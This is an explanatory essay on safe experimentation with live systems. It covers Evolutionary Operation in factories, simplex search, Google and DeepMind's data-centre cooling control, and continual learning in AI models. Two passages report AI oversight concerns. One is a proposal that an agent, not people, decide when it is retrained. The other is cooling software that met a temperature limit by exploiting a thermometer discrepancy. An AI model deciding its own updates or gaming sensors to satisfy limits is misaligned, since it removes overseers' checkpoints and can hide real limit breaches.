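# Safe learning from live deployment: what experiments on running factories and managed ecosystems teach about AI agents

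## Experimenting on systems that must keep working

A running-process experiment is a deliberate, measured change to a system that keeps delivering its normal output. For example, an engineer might run a chemical reactor two degrees hotter for a week, compare the yield with the previous week's, and sell the product of both weeks. A fisheries agency might allow a larger catch on one fishing ground than on a similar one nearby to see how the two stocks respond. Nobody can stop these systems for an experiment, because customers are waiting for the chemical and people live off the fish.

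Most language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, stop learning before they are released to the public. Some AI companies have started to let a few models keep changing in response to what happens in use, and some researchers want this to become normal. Engineers have done similar experiments on working factories since the 1950s, and they had to find out how to learn from a system without wrecking it.

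### Why the laboratory is not enough

Experimenting in a laboratory, a pilot plant (a small working version of the real plant) or a computer simulation is safer than experimenting on the real system, and industry does a great deal of it. But the settings that perform best there are often not quite the best on the real system. Rutten (2015) gives three reasons for this in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*.

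Settings that work in a laboratory flask may not work in the full plant, which has different equipment and surroundings. A large tank also sheds heat more slowly for its volume than a flask does, so it may need a different temperature. Simulations leave out some of the variation in the physical process, a problem engineers call plant-model mismatch, so the settings chosen with them are best only for the model. Even settings that transferred perfectly would slowly go out of date, because machines warm up and wear out, sensors drift, and raw materials differ from batch to batch, especially in food production.

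Roboticists call the same difficulty the sim-to-real gap. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) list some of its causes in their paper *Position*, where they argue that AI systems should keep learning after release. Friction and mass are hard to model precisely, rendered images differ from real camera images, and a real robot's joints wear.

Laboratory work is still useful. In Rutten's account, people use it to find roughly the right region, then fine-tune with live experiments. But they have to run the two kinds of experiment very differently.

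Offline, experimenters push settings to extremes to learn which ones matter and which combination works best, and much of what they produce may be unsaleable. On a live process, they make small changes, called perturbations, around the reference condition, meaning the best settings known so far. They then measure the response, which is an outcome such as yield or purity. Small perturbations are unlikely to ruin a batch. They also keep the arithmetic easy, because a very simple equation describes most processes well over a short enough range.

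But small perturbations have small effects, which ordinary day-to-day variation can hide. If δ is the difference the experimenter hopes to detect and σ is the typical size of the random variation, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to (σ/δ)², so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many measurements. In a laboratory, where every run uses time and materials, that would be prohibitively expensive, and offline experimenters try to keep the number of runs to a strict minimum. A live plant is making the product anyway, so extra runs cost little as long as the product still sells, and Rutten therefore describes their number as typically unlimited.

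Live experiments also cope better with drift. Most offline methods assume that the optimum stays fixed, whereas people experimenting on the live process can follow it as it moves, provided it moves more slowly than they can react. Smaller perturbations make this harder, because each experiment takes longer and the drift must therefore be slower for anyone to keep up.

The other weakness of small steps is that they can stop at a local optimum, the best setting in its neighbourhood, when a better one exists further away. Suppose a reactor yields 76 tonnes a day at 150 degrees and 80 at 156, drops to 70 at 165, then climbs to 90 at 180. An engineer who starts at 150 and moves two degrees at a time will reach 156, find that both neighbouring settings are worse, and stop without learning that 180 is better. Rutten accepts this because the process has still improved. That is reasonable if earlier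 offline work chose a starting point from which small steps lead to the best setting, but much less so otherwise.

### Good results now or knowledge for later

The idea behind live experimentation comes from the statistician George Box, whose Evolutionary Operation made it routine for factories to try small changes during normal production. Box wrote, in a passage Rutten quotes, that a process should generate "product plus information on how to improve the product". Getting that information usually means losing some product, though Box's wording suggests otherwise.

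Suppose the earlier reactor now reliably makes 80 tonnes a day. Its manager guesses that a setting far from the current one has a one-in-four chance of yielding 90 tonnes a day and a three-in-four chance of yielding 74. The expected yield is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 74 = 78 tonnes. The current setting is therefore the better choice on any single day, and a manager who judges each day separately will never try the other one.

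But the result of a trial stays useful after the trial ends. If the daily figures are so noisy that it takes 20 days to be sure which setting is better, the trial loses an average of 2 tonnes a day, or 40 tonnes in total. The manager then keeps the better setting, which produces 90 tonnes a day with probability one quarter and 80 otherwise. That averages 82.5 tonnes a day, a gain of 2.5, so the plant makes up the 40 tonnes in another 16 days. If the plant runs for 100 days in all, the trial raises its total output by 160 tonnes on average, but if it runs for only 30, the trial lowers it by 15.

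Researchers describe the choice between using the best option known so far and trying a less certain one as a trade-off between exploiting and exploring. The example depends on two assumptions, that the manager can always go back to 80 tonnes and that the worst possible outcome is 74. If the untried setting might crack the reactor, the average is the wrong thing to look at, because later good days can't make up for losing the plant. Because of drift, a setting that lost the trial in winter might also win it in summer, so the manager may have to repeat the trial.

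### How an AI model stops learning

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, which are numbers called weights. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes the usual stages of development. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then connect it to other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, and release it.

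From that point the weights normally stay fixed until the developers release a new version. Every user gets the same checkpoint, a saved version of the model that developers can test, deploy or restore. Developers work this way partly because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and partly because keeping the model fixed means that users get the same model the testers examined.

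Behdin and colleagues call this pattern "train-then-fix" and think it has suited the field's best-known demonstrations better than ordinary use. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not learn during its matches and did not need to, because the rules of Go don't change and a match is short. Most working systems face a changing world, and the paper gives four reasons for this. The system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a service that keeps recommending one kind of video changes what its viewers like. Outside conditions shift with seasons, markets and worn hardware. People revise what they want the system to do. And situations come up that did not appear in training. The performance of a fixed model follows a sawtooth pattern over the years, declining until someone retrains it and then declining again.

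The paper's remedy is online learning, which repeatedly updates an AI system from the results of its own use. This requires a reward signal, a number that is computed from outcomes or user reactions and that training is meant to increase. The paper limits its case to systems with a reward signal that people can trust, and it gives click-through rates, revenue and the share of suggestions that users accept as examples of reliable feedback. A company can record these reliably, but the paper says little about whether they measure what anyone wanted from the system.

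### Three ways an agent can learn after release

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. It can still learn to some extent when its weights are fixed.

An AI agent can learn within a session because the model's context, the text it works from, contains everything the user has typed and every error message and search result so far. If a user corrects a coding agent once, it will probably avoid the same mistake for the rest of the session, but the correction is lost when the session ends.

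An agent can also learn through stored notes. The agent or its user writes them in a file, and the software puts that file into the context next time. The notes last as long as somebody keeps them, and anyone who can open the file can read, correct or delete them.

Finally, developers can change the weights by training the model further on records of its use. The company Cursor does this with its coding models, sometimes within hours of collecting users' responses. A change to shared weights affects everyone who uses the model, including people who took no part in the recorded sessions. Nobody can tell what the model has learned just by reading the new weights.

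People disagree about how much an AI can learn without changes to its weights. According to Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* is optimistic about that approach. It reports that newer models make better use of their notes, though one of them, Kimi K2.5, still brings up irrelevant ones. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, thinks notes will never be enough for an AI to do a whole job as well as a person. Patel imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone, each of whom plays for one session and leaves written advice for the next. However long the line, none of them will play well on the first try. The analogy fits skills that people acquire by practice, but it is weaker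 for the many things a new employee learns by being told, such as which client hates phone calls. It isn't obvious how much of a typical job depends on each kind of learning.

Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, argues more generally in the abstract of his 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*, that "we need agents that learn continually." He and Khurram Javed, who have founded a company to build such agents, explain why in an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation that needs constant adjustment to the part of the world the agent is in. They think a better simulator would not solve this, because a simulator is also far simpler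 than the real world, and engineers have to notice its errors and correct them by hand. Javed accepts training a model heavily before release, but objects to stopping there.

One practical obstacle is that training a network on new material tends to damage its existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the problem as notoriously hard to solve, but Sutton considers it "totally curable".

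The safety objection is that people can test a fixed model thoroughly before anyone depends on it. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model gets worse as the world changes, so leaving it unchanged is also risky. This is true, but it only partly answers the objection, since developers can also retrain at intervals and test each new version before releasing it. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way of learning, but they would rather the agent, not people, decided when it happens. That would remove a natural moment for checking, and Patel points out that with daily updates there would be no distinct stage between training and deployment at which to run safety tests.

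### Six questions to ask of a live experiment

The safety of a live experiment depends more on how people set it up than on the type of system. Six questions cover most of what matters, and they apply to reactors, rivers and language models.

1. What does the experimenter change? Two degrees on a thermostat is a change to one setting, and everyone can see which. An update to a model's weights may alter its behaviour on tasks that nobody had in mind.

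2. Who sets the bounds? Someone has to decide how far a change may go, preferably before the results start coming in and preferably someone who doesn't profit from going further.

3. What do people measure? Yield in tonnes is close to what a plant's owner cares about. A user's click may be a long way from what the user, or anyone else, cares about.

4. How soon would harm show? A bad batch turns up in the laboratory the same day. Overfishing may take years to appear in the catch, and by then the managers may have repeated the mistake several times over.

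5. Who can stop it? It helps if the person who first sees the trouble also has the authority to end the experiment. If a committee has to meet first, the answer to the previous question matters a good deal more.

6. Can anyone undo it? Engineers call the return of a live system to an earlier version or setting a rollback. For a thermostat it takes a moment. Restoring an earlier checkpoint brings back the old weights just as surely, but it does not unsend the emails an agent sent in the meantime, and a fish stock that has collapsed may not recover when the boats stay in port.

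## Chemical plants: small changes during normal production

George Box developed Evolutionary Operation in the 1950s while at Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British chemical company. In *Evolutionary Operation* (1957), he argued that a shortage of technical staff was holding back improvement, and proposed a method that a plant's own workers could run during normal production.

The name comes from an analogy with natural selection. Workers try small variations on a process and keep the ones that do better. Unlike random mutations, these variations follow a fixed pattern, so workers can calculate the effect of each setting by hand. According to Rutten, Box and Hunter later published worksheets for these calculations.

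### One phase, step by step

The people running the plant first choose two or three settings they think matter. Bender, Douglass and Kramer, in *Evolutionary Operations*, recommend at most one or two, because a production line with its existing staff can't cope with studying everything at once.

A hypothetical reactor makes about 80 tonnes a day at 120 degrees and 5 bar. Its team decides to try temperatures two degrees higher and lower and pressures 0.2 bar higher and lower, expecting the product to stay within specification throughout. They run the reference condition for a day, then each of the four combinations of high and low for a day. On a chart of temperature against pressure, the four combinations form a square around the reference condition, so people call them the corners and the reference condition the centre.

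Running all five conditions once makes a cycle. The team repeats the cycle without changing the conditions until they know enough to make a decision, and all of those cycles together make a phase. Here are the average yields after nine cycles, or 45 days:

| Condition | Temperature (°C) | Pressure (bar) | Average yield (tonnes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 (reference) | 120 | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| y2 (low, low) | 118 | 4.8 | 79.6 |
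| y3 (high, high) | 122 | 5.2 | 81.0 |
| y4 (high, low) | 122 | 4.8 | 80.6 |
| y5 (low, high) | 118 | 5.2 | 79.8 |

The team finishes each cycle before starting another because a plant's performance drifts over time. If a hot week lowers the yield, it does so by about the same amount under all five conditions, so the differences between them barely change. *EVOPeration* (Roesler, 2007) also recommends shuffling the order within each cycle, so that the same condition doesn't always fall on, say, the day after cleaning.

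The team then calculates four figures from the averages:

- Effect of temperature: A = (y3 + y4 − y2 − y5)/2 = 1.1
- Effect of pressure: B = (y3 + y5 − y2 − y4)/2 = 0.3
- Interaction: AB = (y2 + y3 − y4 − y5)/2 = 0.1
- Change in mean: (y2 + y3 + y4 + y5 − 4·y1)/5 = 0.2

A is the average yield of the two hot corners minus the average yield of the two cool ones, and B is the same difference for pressure. Both estimates use data from all four corners, so the team learns more from each day than it would by testing temperature for a few weeks and then pressure.

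Varying temperature and pressure together also shows their interaction, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't predict. At low pressure, the extra four degrees added 1.0 tonnes (80.6 − 79.6). At high pressure, they added 1.2 tonnes (81.0 − 79.8). The interaction, AB, is half the difference, or 0.1 tonnes. That is tiny, but in some processes two changes that are harmless separately do damage together.

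The change in mean is the average yield across all five conditions minus the yield at the reference condition. It measures how much yield the plant gains or loses each day by running the experiment instead of staying at the reference condition.

To judge whether any of these figures reflects more than chance, the team needs to know how much yields vary from day to day. Suppose daily yields at a fixed setting have a standard deviation σ of 1.2 tonnes. An average over n days then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of σ/√n. Each effect adds and subtracts four such averages and halves the result, so its standard error is √4 × (σ/√n)/2, which is also σ/√n. The usual limit is two standard errors, so the team takes an effect seriously only if it exceeds 2σ/√n. The change in mean has a standard error √20/5 times that of a single average, so its limit is about 1.79σ/√n.

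With σ = 1.2 and n = 9, the limits are 0.8 for the effects and 0.72 for the change in mean. Only A, at 1.1, exceeds its limit. After a single cycle, the limit for the effects would have been 2.4, and the team would have detected none. In the first cycle of a new programme, the team doesn't have its own estimate of σ, so Bender and colleagues take one from earlier work on the process.

These limits are not very strict. If none of the settings made any difference, each figure would still cross its limit about one time in twenty, and at least one of the four would do so about one time in six. People who check the results after every cycle and stop as soon as a figure crosses its limit will get false alarms more often than that. This would be a serious flaw in a drug trial, but in the reactor a false alarm moves the temperature by only two degrees, to a setting about as good as the old one, and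 the next phase gives the team a chance to notice. According to Rutten, Box and Draper showed in 1968 that even programmes with few cycles per phase can improve a process surprisingly well.

### Who decides what to do next

The team posts the results on an information board, which Bender and colleagues want displayed prominently in the plant so that anyone interested can follow them. Box left the decision about what to do next to a committee of plant staff, managers and a statistician. Rutten notes that Box gave no fixed rule for when a phase should end or which operating conditions the plant should move to afterwards.

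In the example, the committee could make 122 degrees the new reference temperature, leave the pressure unchanged, and begin a second phase around that point. It could instead move to y3, the best corner, or try a few days at 123 and 124 degrees and start the next phase from whichever did best. If no effect had stood out, it could have run more cycles, spaced the conditions further apart, replaced pressure with another setting, or stopped.

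One advantage of leaving this to people is that they can weigh concerns other than yield. A hotter reactor may use more steam or produce a darker product, and a committee can take account of that without having foreseen it. An automatic procedure needs all of these concerns combined into one number. In 2003 Byun and Kim proposed a way to do this for Evolutionary Operation, using desirability functions, which convert each response to a common scale and combine them into a single index. Somebody has to choose the scales and weights before the results come in, and the procedure will optimize the index even if they chose badly.

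The disadvantage is that two committees could look at the same board and make different decisions, and a committee that badly wants a certain answer can keep ordering cycles until it appears. The method also can't be automated, because its central step is a discussion. Formal rules for which settings to raise or lower took more than thirty years to appear, and according to Rutten, even those didn't specify the exact direction or size of the change.

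Roesler describes a whole programme at an invented plant. In the laboratory, the best yield was 97%, at 142 degrees with a reaction time of six hours, but the first batch in the plant yielded only about 87%. In the first cycle, the five conditions yielded between 87% and 90% with no clear pattern. After five cycles the plant's engineers could see a direction, and they moved the centre to 143 degrees and six hours ten minutes. After four phases they had reached 145 degrees, with the time still at six hours ten minutes.

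In that last phase the centre yielded 97% and the corners 94, 95, 95 and 96%. Roesler gives the standard deviation as 1.6 points, so the limit for the effects after five cycles is about 1.4, and neither the temperature effect nor the time effect reaches it. But the change in mean is −1.6, beyond its limit of 1.3. No change in temperature or time clearly raises the yield, and the corners are on average worse than the centre, as an engineer would expect at the maximum yield.

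Roesler's engineer keeps the programme running anyway, in case the raw materials change or someone replaces a thermocouple. This is sensible, but while the plant cycles through the five conditions, its yield averages 1.6 points lower than if it stayed at the centre. Running the programme occasionally might be better than running it permanently, depending on how quickly the best settings drift.

### The price of small steps

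Taking smaller steps may reduce the yield lost to experimenting, but it requires more measurements. Over a short range, halving the step roughly halves its effect, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many measurements.

An effect of size E reaches the limit 2σ/√n after n = (2σ/E)² cycles. If E is half of σ, that takes 16 cycles. Halving the step reduces E to a quarter of σ, so the team needs 64 cycles. If each cycle tests five conditions for one day each, the experiment grows from 80 days to 320.

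Even this is optimistic. If an effect is exactly as large as the limit, chance will push its measured value below the limit half the time. To detect the effect about five times in six, the team needs 36 cycles with the larger step and 144 with the smaller one.

On a smooth hill, smaller steps don't reduce the total product lost in reaching a given precision, because the plant loses less per day but needs more days. Suppose the plant is partway up a slope. The corners on the uphill side gain about as much as the corners on the downhill side lose. That leaves the loss from the hill's curvature, which grows with the square of the step. If the step is s, the average loss per day at a corner is c·s² and the number of days needed for a given precision is K/s², where c and K are constants. The total loss is c·s² × K/s² = c·K, which doesn't depend on the step size.

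Suppose that running at the corners loses an average of 0.4 tonnes a day and the team needs 16 cycles, or 64 days at corners. The total loss is 25.6 tonnes. Halving the step cuts the loss to 0.1 tonnes a day, but the team then needs 256 days at corners, so the total loss is still 25.6 tonnes.

Small steps do protect a plant from cliffs, where a slightly larger change causes a sudden, much larger loss. At some temperature the reaction may run away, crystals may block a pipe, or an impurity may exceed the customer's limit and ruin a whole batch. The loss there is not quadratic, so the argument above does not apply. A team that knows where a cliff is can keep a margin from it and take larger steps in other directions, so small steps are most useful when nobody knows where the cliffs are. They also protect the plant only if the team would notice trouble from one step before taking the next.

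That protection can greatly delay finding a better setting. If the better setting yields one extra tonne a day, finding it 240 days later means losing 240 tonnes of production, more than nine times the loss from the experiment itself. The best settings may also have changed by then.

### Replacing the worst point

In 1962 Spendley and colleagues proposed a version that needs far fewer measurements. It uses a simplex, a shape with one more corner than there are settings, so for two settings it is a triangle. The plant runs once at each corner's combination of settings, then replaces the worst corner with its mirror image on the other side of the remaining corners.

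For k settings, the new point is r = (2/k) × (the sum of the k remaining points) − w, where w is the worst point. Suppose the invented reactor yields 79.6 tonnes at 118 degrees and 4.8 bar, 80.6 at 122 degrees and 4.8 bar, and 80.2 at 120 degrees and 5.2 bar. The first point is the worst, and its reflection has a temperature of 122 + 120 − 118 = 124 degrees and a pressure of 4.8 + 5.2 − 4.8 = 5.2 bar. The plant runs at those settings next, which moves the triangle towards higher temperatures and requires only one new measurement.

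Two rules keep the triangle from getting stuck. Operators never discard the newest point on the next move, because reflecting it would return the triangle to its previous position. If a point survives k + 1 moves in a row, they measure it again, because its good result may have been due to chance. Otherwise the triangle can circle a mediocre setting for a long time.

*Evolutionary Operation in Action* (Lowe, 1974) discusses several attempts to overcome the shortcomings of Box's method. Lowe knew of only one, the triangle method, that companies had used to any extent. A later variant by Nelder and Mead lets the triangle grow and shrink, and it became very popular for finding the best value of a mathematical function on a computer. Rutten considers it a poor fit for a working plant. A growing triangle may land on a setting that ruins the product, and a shrinking one soon has corners too close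 together to tell their results apart.

### How noise and extra settings slow the search

Rutten compared Box's method and the basic simplex on an artificial hill, because the same comparison would be very hard to run on a real plant, where nobody can adjust the noise at will. The true response was 200 minus 128 times the sum of the squared settings, with each setting between −1 and 1, which gives a smooth hill with a single peak at 200. Every run started at a response of about 84 and succeeded if it reached 190 within 51,200 measurements. Rutten varied the noise, the step size and the number of settings (from two to eight), and ran each combination 30 times with each method.

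Software replaced the committee. It ran every combination of high and low settings once, calculated the effects, and changed the operating conditions if at least one effect was statistically significant. Otherwise it kept the conditions the same and measured again.

Without noise, the simplex always needed fewer measurements than Box's method. With steps of 5% of each setting's range, it took 17 measurements for two settings, compared with 24 for Box's method, and 77 for eight settings, compared with 768. Adding noise changed the result completely. The table shows the results with the same steps when the variance of the true responses was 50 times that of the noise. The medians for the simplex cover only successful runs.

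| Number of settings | Box's method: median measurements | Box's method: successes out of 30 | Simplex: median measurements | Simplex: successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| 3 | 152 | 30 | 315 | 30 |
| 4 | 224 | 30 | 6,157 | 25 |
| 5 | 320 | 30 | 27,663 | 3 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 30 | none | 0 |

The simplex relies on single readings, so one reading that looks good by chance can send it in the wrong direction, and there are more possible wrong directions when there are more settings. Box's method compares averages instead. With eight settings, it estimates each effect by comparing the average of 128 readings with the average of another 128, which cancels most of the noise.

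Step size mattered just as much. In the noisiest condition, where the variance of the true responses was only ten times that of the noise, Box's method with two settings needed a median of 5,416 measurements with steps of 1% of the range, 172 with steps of 5% and 60 with steps of 10%. At one measurement a day, 5,416 measurements would take nearly fifteen years. On a machine that settles at once and has a sensor reading every minute, they would take less than four days, which is why Rutten thinks modern sensors make the method worth trying again. The simplex did even worse with small steps. With two settings and steps of 1%, it never reached the target when the noise variance was at least a hundredth of the signal variance. When a process is far from the right region, Rutten recommends using the simplex to get roughly there quickly, then Box's method for fine tuning.

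The number of runs in a cycle is a bigger problem for Box's method. Trying every combination of k settings takes 2^k runs, so six settings need 64 runs a cycle and eight need 256. Rutten found that the method still worked with a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, which can be as few as 16 for eight settings. With fewer runs, however, some interactions can't be separated from the effects of single settings. This doesn't matter if the interactions are small, but a plant that runs only a fraction of the combinations may never try the pair of changes that does the damage. Rutten's simulated hill had no interactions, so the simulations could not show the effect of leaving combinations out. It also had no sudden drops or drift, and a wrong move led only to extra measurements. The results are good evidence of how fast the two methods find a summit, but very little evidence of how safely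 they do it.

Rutten also asked how sure the software should be before moving. Requiring more certainty means fewer wrong moves but longer phases. For processes with many settings, the total effort was about the same across a wide range of certainty levels. Rutten advises accepting less certainty when measurements come slowly or the process drifts, because the optimum may otherwise move before the software finds it.

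### What working plants gained

Rutten writes that companies made moderate use of the method in its first two decades, and a 1966 review by Hunter and Kittrell collected many profitable cases. Bacon (1967), in *Application of EVOP and Other Optimization Techniques to Processing Plants*, reports successful adoption in various industries and attributes it to the method's low cost and simplicity. Bacon worked for Du Pont of Canada, a chemical and fibre company, but was writing for mining engineers, and the method's record in ore processing was more mixed. Some plants had encouraging results, while others had difficulty because large variations in the incoming ore hid the effects of small changes.

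Rutten summarises several of the best-documented gains since then, which come from different industries. In 1971 Hunter and Chacko described a chemical unit making polymer latex, where the team varied the addition time, temperature and stirring rate. The team found that shorter production times still gave the required optical density, and throughput rose by about 25%. In 2005 Kvist and Thyregod reported a programme on the fermentation of an industrial enzyme, in which varying the acidity, temperature and nutrient supply raised the yield by 45%. They split the trials into blocks so that conditions only had to stay stable for four or five consecutive batches, which made the comparison less vulnerable to slow changes in the plant.

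A gain of 45% from small steps suggests that the original settings were far from the best. It is hard to know how common that is.

In two automated cases, the method followed a process as it changed. Hulthén and Evertsson used it in 2011 to adjust the speed of a cone crusher, a machine that breaks rock, as the rock varied and the machine's parts wore down. They estimated a possible improvement of 5% to 20% over a fixed speed, though the method was too slow to follow short-term changes in the rock. Holmes and Mergen used it on a pet-food line to keep the finished pellets at the right moisture by adjusting two oven temperatures. After 18 hours the moisture became unstable. The investigators found that the pellets' moisture on entering the oven and the rate at which they passed through it now mattered more than the temperatures, so they switched to controlling those two variables. The likely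 cause was a rainstorm that had raised the humidity in the plant.

The pet-food team noticed the problem by comparing two estimates of the same variation. One was the ordinary variance of all the measurements, and the other used only the differences between consecutive measurements. A slow shift in the process inflates the first but barely affects the second, so when the two diverge, something outside the experiment is probably affecting the result. The check takes little effort and catches changes in factors that nobody had thought to include in the experiment.

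All of these are reports of success, mostly by people who ran the programme, and Rutten's summaries include no comparison with a similar plant that was left alone. A company whose programme found nothing would have had little reason to publish it. Some of the most spectacular figures come from laboratories, where a ruined batch costs little and the starting point may be very poor. For example, Pansuriya and Singhal reported a 17-fold increase in the output of an enzyme in 2010. Many of the applications published since 1966 are also laboratory work.

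### Why most plants never used it

Rutten searched a database of scientific publications for the years 2000 to 2014 and found 107 results for Evolutionary Operation. A search for response surface methodology, the standard family of methods for offline experiments, found 37,135. Companies rarely write up routine work, so publications are a poor measure of what factories do, but unpublished work alone can hardly explain a gap that large.

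In 1974, Lowe and two General Electric researchers, Hahn and Dershowitz, tried to explain the slow uptake. According to Rutten's summary of Lowe's paper, Lowe blamed the attitudes of process supervisors. They refused to believe a statistical test when their eyes and experience told them that two sets of numbers were the same. They would not accept any experiment that might produce substandard product or push costs above the standard. When they did agree to one, they usually asked for the smallest change the instruments could register, and they wanted a substantial improvement quickly.

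Those last two demands are incompatible. If a supervisor insists on the smallest possible step, the experiment may need hundreds of days to produce a visible result. After a month or two without one, the supervisor would reasonably conclude that the method doesn't work.

Hahn and Dershowitz surveyed companies, and the most common reason they heard for not using the method was reluctance to disturb a manufacturing process that was already making good product. They thought senior managers could remedy this by taking an active part and creating a climate that welcomed new ideas. Nearly forty years later, Torbeck (2012), in *Tools in Waiting*, gave much the same explanation for the drug industry. Companies had often spent years getting a process to an accepted level of performance, and even if that level was poor, managers would not let anyone experiment with it, least of all the factory-floor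 operators for whom Box had designed the method. Torbeck hoped that changes in drug regulation would give the method an opening.

There were technical reasons too. Until recently most plants lacked the sensors and computers to run the method automatically, so people had to take the measurements and do the calculations. From the 1970s engineers could build models of a process from the laws of physics and chemistry, and Rutten suspects that these models drew attention away from live experiments. In 2015 Rutten still knew of no commercial software for running such a programme.

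The supervisors' caution was reasonable. A spoiled batch can be traced to a day and a person, whereas a gain of one per cent can't be seen without statistics, and someone who doesn't know which changes would ruin a batch has good reason to leave the settings alone. But plants didn't always leave them alone. On visits to companies, in the packaging industry for instance, Rutten found that every operator had their own machine settings, some of them vastly different from a colleague's. When the output went wrong, operators changed the settings by trial and error until it was right again. These factories were already varying their processes, apparently with no plan for comparing the results.

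## Cooling plants: learning inside hard safety limits

People running Evolutionary Operation can tolerate an occasional bad trial, because a small step rarely wastes more than a little product. But some systems have limits that nobody may cross even once. A reactor may explode above a certain temperature, and a hall full of servers may fail if it gets too hot. Software that searches for the best value of a formula can try a forbidden setting and discard the result. *Feasible-Side Global Convergence in Experimental Optimization* (Bunin, François and Bonvin, 2014) points out that engineers can't do this with a real plant, because the trial may already have hurt someone or ruined the equipment.

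Engineers can keep the experiment away from the safety limit and have a dependable backup ready to take over. Google did both when it let software run the cooling in its data centres.

### Google's data centres

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A typical cooling plant removes it with chillers (large refrigerators for water), pumps, and towers that release the heat outdoors. Operators set many temperatures and flow rates, and the best combination changes with the weather and the amount of heat to remove.

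In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings to the operators. The operators learned some new habits from it, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which changed the settings itself.

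Every five minutes, this software collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and the software picked the most efficient combination that met the safety limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, some of which applied before any setting changed. The software discarded actions it had little confidence in and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. This second check would still work if the neural networks were badly wrong.

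The other safeguards dealt with trouble during operation. The software stayed in constant contact with the plant, and a monitor checked for violations. If it found one, the plant switched automatically and gradually to a neutral state. The ordinary control rules remained available as a backup. Operators could take over at any time, and their instructions overrode the software's. Google limited the software to a narrower range of settings than was possible, accepting smaller savings for the sake of reliability, and planned to widen the range later.

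Gamble and Gao report that the energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and about 30% below it nine months later. They attribute the improvement to more training data. But they compared the plants with their own past performance, so milder weather or better maintenance could explain some of the gain. They also don't report how often the safeguards activated, which would have been the best evidence of how safely the software ran.

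### Live trials in two buildings

A later project had a much better comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building controls supplier. One was at a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings, and the other was at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

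Each trial lasted three months. The learning software and Trane's ordinary controller, which follows fixed rules, controlled the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The software used about 9% less energy than the ordinary controller at the university and 13% less at the complex.

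Engineers had improved the ordinary controller's rules before the trials, so savings at an average plant might be larger. But the trials ran between seasons, and the software saved less when it was hot and demand was high, because the machines were then close to full capacity and it had fewer choices. The team also kept correcting the software during the trials, so the results don't show how it would perform without their help.

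The software made a decision every five minutes, in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within fixed limits such as the coldest water a chiller may produce.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the relevant temperatures, flows and other readings over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design but started from different random weights, so disagreement between them was a sign of uncertainty.
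3. The software rejected any combination that came too close to a limit. If water had to stay below 7 degrees, for instance, and the networks predicted 6.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the combination passed, because 6.8 + 0.1 is below 7. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it failed.
4. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it explored, favouring promising combinations whose results were less certain. Those had passed the same safety check.

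The networks were retrained every day on the latest data. The team wrote rules to decide how many chillers to run, rather than leaving that to the networks, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The ordinary controller ran the building unless an operator flipped a switch to let the plant use the software's settings. Control returned automatically to the ordinary rules if the software broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or couldn't find an acceptable combination of settings. Staff on either team could also switch the software off if its choices made them uncomfortable. In that case, someone at Trane had to turn it back on, so stopping the experiment was easier than restarting it.

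### What made the trials difficult

The university and the complex had 59 limits on settings and 24 on outcomes, such as the temperature of the water supply. The software could check a setting before using it, so it never had to break a limit on settings. It could only predict outcomes, so the team accepted a small number of violations of the outcome limits. The software stayed within those limits about as often as the ordinary controller did.

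Even writing the limits down was hard. Facility managers could tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules contradicted each other and left the software with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the ordinary controller did routinely, and the team relaxed several of these with Trane's agreement. Loosening a safety limit because it gets in the way of an optimizer would normally be alarming, but it was more reasonable here because the ordinary controller had already taken the same actions.

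The plant's old records were less useful than the team had hoped. The ordinary controller nearly always chose the same settings, so its records contained little evidence of what other settings would do. Networks trained on these records often predicted energy use only from the other readings, not from the settings. The team got better results by training only on data from the days when the learning software controlled the plant, although there was about a tenth as much of it.

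Disagreement between sensors caused a subtler problem. At one site the thermometer inside a chiller read two degrees Fahrenheit higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45. The software learned to set the chiller to 47 so that the main thermometer would read 45. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, which is right if the main thermometer was accurate. If the chiller's thermometer was the accurate one, the water was two degrees over the limit even though the main thermometer read 45.

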